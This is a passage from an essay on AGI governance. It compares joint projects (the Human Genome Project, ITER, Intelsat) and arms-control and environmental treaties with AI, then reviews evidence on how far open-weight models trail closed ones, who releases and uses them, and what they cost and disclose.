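- **Comparing each gene with itself.** Celera's ownership went with 0.11 fewer papers a year about a gene, a reduction equal to about 45% of the average. The chance that the gene had a known link to a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower.
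- **Comparing Celera genes with each other.** The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene didn't predict which year it came out, so this comes close to a natural experiment. The yearly number of papers about the later group caught up, but knowledge of what those genes do stayed behind. An extra year of ownership may have cost a year of research permanently.

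She concluded that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by roughly 20–30%. This is unusually good evidence for openness because she compared thousands of similar cases, while most arguments on the subject rest on examples.

Celera's licensing terms probably discouraged work for two reasons. A company that wanted a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which could then develop a similar product. The terms were also hard to interpret, and one academic told Williams she wasn't sure whether they allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students. An AI company that releases a model under a complicated licence could likewise discourage work, including work it doesn't want to prevent.

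Williams cautions that the total loss could be smaller than 20–30%, because some researchers may have moved from Celera's genes to others. She also didn't try to judge whether Celera was good for science overall. If the company sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by a year or two, that could have outweighed the harm to research on 6% of the genes. Her study also can't be used to assess Bostrom's fear about sharing AI research, since publishing a gene's sequence didn't give anyone a decisive advantage.

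### ITER

Fusion releases energy by joining hydrogen nuclei, and it would supply electricity without carbon emissions if engineers could make it practical. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev gave ITER, an international fusion project, its political start at their first meeting, in Geneva in 1985. According to ITER, they called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion. ITER now has seven partners: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. A joint AGI project that included both the United States and China would need a similar membership.

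Europe carries 45.6% of ITER's construction cost and Russia 9.1%, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026). The other five partners each pay the same share as Russia. Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* explains that partners pay some money into a common budget and deliver parts for the reactor. This lets governments spend much of their contribution at home. Their scientists also gain experience that they can use in national programmes. The head of Russia's ITER agency said his country was basing its own fusion programme on the project, according to ITER's *Fusion world*.

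But one late component can delay all the partners. They launched the project in 2007 and are still building the reactor. SpaceWar describes a history of technical challenges and cost overruns. ITER says it has kept to schedule since the beginning of 2024, but this is a revised schedule. The project has not yet produced fusion energy, so its main achievements so far are the reactor's components and the partnership.

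The ITER partnership has survived the war in Ukraine, which ended Russia's cooperation with CERN. ITER's agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner, and a partner that leaves must still deliver its parts, as the head of Russia's ITER centre told TASS. Russia supplies a large magnet coil, devices that heat the fuel and some of the superconducting material. The EU therefore exempted ITER from its sanctions. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes continued reliance on Russian expertise as a dilemma for the EU.

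Some Ukrainians see this as a failure. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) complains that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier since the invasion and calls the arrangement a sanctions exception for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

Both views of ITER are reasonable. Partners who depend on each other's parts have the strong reason to stay together that an agreement between rivals needs, but they have little power over a partner that attacks its neighbour. In an AGI project, a hostile government that nobody could expel might have access to model weights, which would be far more dangerous than access to an unfinished reactor.

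### Intelsat

Intelsat built its global network much faster than ITER is building its reactor. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history and recommends the organization as a model.

The American government could have built the network without other countries. In April 1961, the Soviet Union put the first person in space, and President Kennedy wanted an American victory in response. America was ahead in communications satellites, and a network that also served poorer countries would increase American influence there. The obvious alternative was to leave the work to the telephone company AT&T, which already planned an international system. Its satellites would have moved across the sky, so each country would have needed expensive ground stations to follow them, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve countries outside the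 busy routes between America and Europe.

Congress created COMSAT, a satellite communications company, in 1962. Two years later the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that set up Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Members invested in the network and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered the world in 1969, in time for the moon landing.

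Votes were allocated by use, so the United States, which made the most international calls, began with 60.1%. Under the interim agreement, its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 points beyond the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra votes required for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 points, and the United States could go ahead with the support of those three countries alone. Members rarely needed these rules, because they made most decisions unanimously.

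America's allies accepted this because the agreement was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It limited the American share to 40%, began to transfer management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and allowed members to set up separate regional systems. By then the United States had used its early control to choose the type of satellite, the decision it cared about most.

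A leader in AGI might not do the same. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance grows. A country that expected its AI to speed up its own research would have good reason to think its lead would grow.

Poorer countries had no part in the first Intelsat negotiations. American officials expected them to demand one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would use the United Nations to cause delay. Poorer countries still benefited from the American choice of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat also couldn't charge them more than it charged rich countries. When competition later pushed prices down in rich countries, prices fell in poorer ones too.

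The same rule helped end the arrangement, because rich countries increasingly had their own cables and satellites and saw less reason to support a shared network that kept prices low elsewhere. The end of the Cold War also removed America's main political motive for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat. Most of its long-distance calls were domestic, and its own network, Intersputnik, launched in 1971 and stayed small. For some years America's allies had no good alternative to Intelsat, because Europe had no comparable rocket until 1979 and the US at first prohibited launches of competing satellites from its territory. Supporters of an allied lead could therefore cite Intelsat, since the US had a large advantage, offered its allies good terms and left out its main rival.

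### How close these cases come to AGI

None of the four projects combined high commercial value, high military value and fast progress, as AGI probably would:

| | CERN | Human Genome Project | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial value** | Low | High for drug companies | High, but distant | High |
| **Military value** | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| **Pace** | Decades for each large machine | 13 years, two fewer than planned | Still under construction after 19 years | Worldwide service in five years |
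| **Secrecy** | Public results | Public data within 24 hours | Knowledge for national programmes | Data for members, but not all military technology |
| **Influence on use** | Very little | Some, through the choice of genes and the Bermuda rule | None so far | Considerable, through the type of satellite and equal prices |

Of these projects, Intelsat is the closest to AGI in commercial value, but Forethought cites estimates of about $23 billion for today's satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for AI. Forethought argues that a larger prize makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. That may be true for an ally with no chance of winning alone, but a larger prize can make racing more attractive to two rivals who both expect to win, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

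Military value is a harder obstacle to cooperation. Intelsat could run a mostly commercial network because armed forces had their own classified satellites, and American export rules still kept some technical information from it. Military and civilian uses of AGI may not be as easy to separate, because the same model could be used to plan a vaccine trial and a cyberattack.

Intelsat moved quickly because one country led, few countries negotiated, and they left their hardest disagreements for later. ITER gives rival countries more equal standing and has been much slower, though a fusion reactor is also harder to build than a satellite. Four cases are too few to prove that speed requires unequal power, but anyone who wants a joint AGI project to be both quick and fair should be able to explain why it wouldn't have to choose between the two.

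Joint projects have a more encouraging record of influencing how technology is used. The American government wanted satellites to reach poorer countries and chose a design that did so. The genome project's funders had medically valuable genes sequenced early and required laboratories to release the data. In both cases, the funders made these choices while the technology was still being developed, whereas CERN's members made no comparable choice about the web. A joint AGI project would probably influence how AI is used to address disease or poverty only if its founders wrote such choices into its design, as the European plan does with its research programmes.

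### Choosing the example after the conclusion

Critics can object that people choose whichever precedent supports the plan they already prefer, such as CERN for shared science or the F-35 for an American-led alliance. Forethought fairly openly assumes that any workable plan has to appeal to the United States, which favours Intelsat almost by definition. Forethought also concentrates on Intelsat's early years, when American influence was greatest and the results were best.

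Forethought lists important differences between satellites and AGI. It thinks AGI's larger benefits and America's greater dependence on allies, especially for chips, would make an agreement easier or more desirable, while AGI's military uses and governments' small role in developing it would make one harder. It concludes that the obstacles don't seem insurmountable. But nobody has a way to weigh these differences against each other, so a sceptic could accept all of them and reach the opposite conclusion.

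All four cases also suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember projects that governments funded but forget most of those that never got past a conference. The cases can show how a joint project might work, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely governments are to agree to one. For a fairer test, researchers would list all serious proposals for joint projects, including failures, and choose the relevant features before looking at the results.

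These projects differ from AGI in that governments or their scientists started all four before private companies dominated the field. CERN and ITER had no commercial competitor to displace, the genome project was eight years old when Celera appeared, and Congress created COMSAT before AT&T could build its network. With AGI, several companies already have the leading models, the chips and the customers. Governments would have to buy, regulate or outbuild those companies, which none of the four projects had to do.

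## What treaties on dangerous technologies achieved

CERN and ITER had little military value, so their members risked little by trusting each other. Governments have also made agreements about technologies that could kill millions of people, where a state that complied might lose badly to one that cheated. One of these agreements never took effect, and another nearly eliminated the substances it covered.

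### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains how the offer came about and why it failed.

The State Department had asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other experts for a plan. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, because a state with its own uranium plants could always divert some of the material. In March 1946 they proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium supply and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. National governments could still operate power stations, using fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. It would also do research, including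 on weapons. This plan is closer to a joint AGI project with a monopoly than any other scheme that governments have seriously considered.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, made it tougher. He wanted to remove the great powers' right to veto punishments, including atomic attack, for violators. He also wanted the process to start with a survey of Soviet resources and the United States to hand over its bombs only at the end.

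Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all atomic bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans could learn where the Soviet uranium was, then refuse to give up their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Soviet Union could continue its secret programme after the Americans had disarmed. In principle, the two sides could have exchanged smaller concessions, but they would have had to agree on what each was worth.

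In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last, and one war plan assumed it would probably survive until 1956. Baruch also spent much of his effort on the veto, which critics at the time considered irrelevant because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the UN's permission.

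MacAskill offers his plan for a joint AGI project mainly for a crisis, and the history of the Baruch Plan partly supports him. The war and the destruction of two cities led the United States to adopt a radical proposal as official policy within a year, but the Soviet Union still didn't trust it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. An American AI plan that asked China to open its data centres first would probably meet the same response.

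### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments later settled for a less ambitious bargain. They created the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The agency's work grew greatly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and not acquire such weapons. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All members agreed to support "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

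The inspections work like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors subtract the material they measure at a plant from the amount its records say should be there, and the result should be close to zero. For plutonium, they try to detect a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. This is fairly easy at a power station, where they can count the fuel rods. But if a plant extracts eight tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and measures it with an error of 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors then can't use the accounts to rule out a theft and have to rely more on cameras and seals. Inspectors who compared a data centre's declared work with its capacity would face a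 similar problem.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining. No state has tested a nuclear weapon while it was a non-nuclear member of the treaty.

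That is a much better result than Kennedy feared, but his number was a warning rather than a careful forecast. The treaty also wasn't the only restraint. Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Nobody can say how many of these states would have built bombs without the treaty.

Nuclear inspections have been best at protecting material that states had declared, while war, informants and intelligence agencies exposed much of what states had hidden. In the 1980s Iraq let inspectors visit its declared sites while it worked on a bomb at undeclared ones, and the inspectors discovered the extent of this only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then asked states to accept wider access and environmental sampling, which can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. Iran kept an enrichment plant secret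 until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. An AI agreement that relied on a register of chips would probably be similarly poor at detecting unregistered ones.

Enforcement was even harder, because the IAEA can report violations but can't stop them. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

### Whether the peaceful benefits arrived

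The nuclear bargain is the closest precedent for an agreement that both restricts a dangerous technology and directs it toward society's needs. When President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, he said a special purpose would be to provide "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world".

This mostly didn't happen. About 30 countries have nuclear power stations, and most are rich or large. South Africa has the only working one in Africa. Reactors were expensive and needed strong electricity grids, which poor countries often lacked. The treaty didn't cause these problems, but it provided no money to solve them.

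The IAEA did deliver smaller benefits. In the 1990s it helped eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads disease to people and cattle, from Zanzibar's main island. Workers released huge numbers of males sterilised with radiation, so the wild females that mated with them had no offspring. The agency also trains doctors to use radiotherapy and helps plant breeders develop hardier crops. But the fund that pays for most of this work aims to raise only about €90 million a year, from voluntary contributions. When the agency launched a cancer programme in 2022, more than 20 African countries still had no radiotherapy.

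Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use sometimes undermined efforts to limit weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Exporters then agreed to restrict the most sensitive equipment, which many poorer countries saw as a retreat from the promise to share peaceful nuclear technology fully. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from some of their rules, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That weakened the incentive to join, because India received one of the treaty's main benefits without being a member.

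The treaty set out the restrictions in some detail and provided a budget for inspectors, but it relied on the goodwill of states that had the technology to share its benefits. AI proposals that promise outsiders "access" would leave them similarly dependent on goodwill, unless the proposals also state how much access outsiders would get and who would pay for it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

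The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspectorate. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

Governments could quickly agree to ban biological weapons partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, and his officials considered these weapons unreliable and largely unnecessary for a country with nuclear ones. Inspection would also have been difficult. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before an inspector arrives.

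The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, greatly expanded its programme within about two years of signing. It set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the full scale of the programme became known only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the leak in 1992.

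Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Such suspicion makes an unverified ban fragile, because even if the American government was complying, it had no good way to prove it.

States negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft agreement, arguing that inspections would miss determined cheats and expose commercial secrets and biodefence work. The convention still has no inspectors and only a handful of permanent staff.

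The treaty may have done some good. No government today openly claims a right to these weapons, and scientists who refuse to work on them can point to a legal ban. But nobody can measure how much cheating the treaty prevented, because it produced no reliable information about who was cheating.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol deals with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, though researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused it.

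The original agreement only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Each country calculates its use with a simple formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty weights each gas by the damage it does. A tonne of CFC-115, for example, counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. Countries could therefore decide which gases to cut first.

Members also agreed to stop trading these chemicals with nonmembers, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. MacAskill and Belfield propose similar pressure for AI. Trade measures weren't enough to persuade China and India, which wanted cheap refrigerators and had contributed little to the damage. They joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal representation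 on its board. The fund has approved more than $4 billion in projects. Poorer countries also had about ten more years to stop using CFCs.

Substitutes mattered at least as much. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected it could sell replacements if regulation created a market for them. Some CFC users found simpler solutions. Electronics companies, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to do without cleaning.

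As substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals improved, members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its rules. A two-thirds vote can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds even members who voted against it. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production in 1996, and poorer ones in 2010. Members have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals the protocol originally set out to eliminate. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

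There was at least one serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the emissions without China's permission because the gas drifted to their instruments, but a data centre training a forbidden model releases nothing comparable.

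The protocol's most useful feature for anyone who wants to limit AI is probably that members started with modest cuts and had a way to tighten them. Those who want AI to serve poorer countries might learn more from the Multilateral Fund. Unlike anything in the nuclear treaty, it had a budget, a defined purpose and a board that rich countries couldn't control alone.

### A test that rivals ran together

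In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They didn't ratify it for years because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions, a question they eventually decided to settle by experiment.

Each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while scientists from both sides measured it, first in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and then at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens shows how powerful the explosion is. The Soviets had favoured measuring ground vibrations from far away. By comparing the methods on the same explosions, each country could see how far to trust the other's. The White House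 said on the day of the second test that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

The cooperation surprised some participants. The Soviet hosts invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The same article put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that personal contact with American physicists was more important than the measurements. The treaty finally took effect in 1990.

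*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that rivals can develop checks together while they still compete. It is a good precedent, partly because the two governments finished it only nine months after agreeing to it in December 1987. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar by measuring one declared training run in each country, perhaps with a small model that contained no secrets.

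But the scientists in 1988 were measuring an explosion whose time and place they knew, which is much easier than finding a hidden one. The treaty also didn't limit how many weapons either side could build. And relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, so the experiment was partly a result of trust. The contacts it started lasted for more than 20 years, but neither government publicly marked the experiment's 30th anniversary in 2018, as the James Martin Center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* notes.

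### How AI compares

The nuclear column below covers both the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty:

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Large nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectability** | Fairly good, because bombs need rare materials and special plants | Very poor | Good, from air samples | Good, from vibrations in the ground | Large data centres are visible, but not what they compute |
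| **Number of makers** | Nine states | Unknown; many laboratories have the equipment | A few large companies made most of them | A few states | A few companies lead, with more close behind |
| **Substitutes** | Alliances for security, other sources for electricity | Other weapons | Yes, at moderate cost | Smaller tests | Specialised AI for some uses |
| **Civilian value** | Moderate, mainly electricity and medicine | None for the weapons, very high for the biology | High, but replaceable | Very low | Very high |
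| **Visible harm** | Two destroyed cities | Few confirmed attacks | The ozone hole | Little from underground tests | Cyberattacks, but no catastrophe |

AI has the civilian value of biotechnology and, at the frontier, a supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one, so it is hard to say which treaty is the closest precedent. The ozone agreement had the best results, but it also addressed the easiest problem, because companies could stop making CFCs and still sell refrigerators. A company that stopped developing general AI could sell specialised systems, but these wouldn't provide everything its customers hoped to get from AGI.

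### Do the lessons transfer?

Sceptics can argue that arms control works only when inspectors can recognise a violation without learning too much about a country's other military systems. Nuclear inspections meet this condition reasonably well, because an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Negotiations on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, largely because inspections could not meet the condition. A spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it, and the Americans feared that close inspection would expose sensitive information about their other space systems.

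AI looks more like the satellites. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that forbidden computing leaves no physical trace for inspectors to find, and that a thorough inspection could expose information about every bank, hospital or army using the same data centre.

Zaidi and Dafoe add another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs give it little security, so it can stop building them. Nobody has identified a similar stopping point for AI, where a better model might always be worth having.

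Hatz, who reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology, argues that a precedent can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show which plans would fail and make ambitious ones easier to discuss. This is true, but it is a better reason to study these treaties than to expect similar ones to work.

States can sometimes make a technology easier to check. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s most long-range missiles stood in underground silos that looked very different from space centres, and the two countries could limit them without on-site inspections. Governments could try to create a similar difference by requiring companies to train frontier models only at separate, registered sites. Companies would resist because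 they save money by switching chips between training and serving customers, but the separation would help inspectors tell training sites from other data centres.

The two sides may disagree most about how many failures of an agreement are acceptable. Three more countries have tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and most people still consider the treaty worth having, because each new nuclear state made the world somewhat more dangerous without ending it. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually could accept an AI treaty with a similar record. Scher and colleagues, who think a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, would need an agreement that works better than any of these treaties has.

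## What open models have done in practice

Companies have released open models for years without a treaty, so there is more direct evidence about openness than about joint AGI projects or limits on training. How much that evidence matters for AGI depends partly on how close open models are to the frontier.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The four-month figure is the average time between the two dates.

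Four months is probably the low end for the lag, because it relies on a strict test of "clearly better". Benchmark results are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of them. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it had needed a higher estimated score instead, the lag would be six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

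Epoch AI gives two other reasons the true gap may be larger. Companies don't always release their best closed models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

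In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also put models into simulated company networks and counted how many steps of a long attack they completed without help. In one simulation, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

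The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these tests can't show what open or closed models could do to a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Its results cover only hacking, and it cautioned that they don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

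Later tests, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists, give slightly longer lags:

| Test | Date | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
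| Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the gap has started to widen again. A lag of four to seven months is close to the six months the leader needs in Bostrom's example. But according to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually closer to each other than that, so a company that wants to slow down has to worry about closed rivals before open ones.

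### Who releases them, and why

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, developed mainly by DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Mistral in France publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others. American open models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

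The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* explains that Chinese companies publish weights to encourage developers to build on their models. A developer who has built a product around Qwen may later pay Alibaba for computing or for a stronger model. Publishing weights probably also suits companies that are short of chips, because other companies then use their own chips to serve many of the users. Even so, Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

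The leading American companies earn their money by selling access to their best models, and releasing the weights for free would undercut those sales. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* adds that they keep even older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. American open releases are also irregular, so a business can't plan around the next one. Companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can work together against theft and other security threats. The think tank proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open models on a fixed schedule, after independent safety tests.

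These motives are mostly commercial, so they could change. Meta stopped releasing weights and soon started again, and OpenAI waited six years between open language models.

### Who uses them

Researchers at MIT, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and other organisations found in 2025 that Chinese models had made up about 17% of downloads from the site over the previous year, compared with about 16% for American models. The site's public counts don't show where downloaders live, and they measure use only roughly. One automated system can download the same file thousands of times, and a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of people with it.

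Hindustan Times reports that the three most popular models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so they may not be typical. But large American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's customer-service agent runs partly on Qwen, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

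*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic rich. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but open models do seem to have become more capable of such work since then.

There is less evidence about poorer countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Many of them probably used DeepSeek's free chatbot, so this is evidence about the effect of a low price and only indirect evidence about the effect of open weights.

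Language projects depend on access to the model weights. The Ugandan team adapted Qwen, and AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has built models for Southeast Asian languages on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. AI Singapore could switch suppliers when a better base model appeared, which gives it some protection against any one company's decisions. Neither project shows how many people now get better healthcare or schooling as a result.

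Researchers who study how a model reaches its answers also need its weights, because they have to look at the calculations inside it. Owners of closed models usually don't allow this. AISI itself uses open models for some of its safety research.

### What a free model costs to run

The weights of Kimi K3 are free to download, but few clinics or schools could afford the chips needed to load them. The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which fill 2,000 gigabytes if each takes up one byte. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and costs about $31,000, so a user needs 25 chips, or nearly $800,000, just to load the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts this to 13 chips and about $400,000, sometimes with a loss of quality.

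Most users therefore rent access to open models. Any company with enough chips can offer one, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. But customers who rent have to send their data to the hosting company, so they lose some of the control that open weights are supposed to give them.

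Small models avoid this problem. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. That performance may be good enough for a translation tool or a clinic's reference assistant.

### What "open" releases disclose

Published weights reveal a model's size and structure, which helps outsiders estimate how much compute was used to train it. Epoch AI has an estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro (about 10²⁵ FLOP) but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

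Most of the leading open releases leave out the training data, and the weights alone don't show what the model learned from. The Swiss model Apertus is unusual because it comes with code that reconstructs its data. Some licences allow any use, while others, such as those for some versions of Kimi, restrict commercial use.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The researchers changed many of the questions and the list of companies for the 2025 edition, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

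Comparisons within that edition don't have this problem, and they suggest that open weights are not a reliable sign of general openness. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose best models are closed, scored 35, 41 and 46. IBM, which also releases open models, scored 95, so open weights and general openness can go together. But a hospital that wants to check a model for gaps in its medical training, as the Meditron team did with its own data, will usually learn little from an open-weight release.

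### Harm and the difficulty of preventing it

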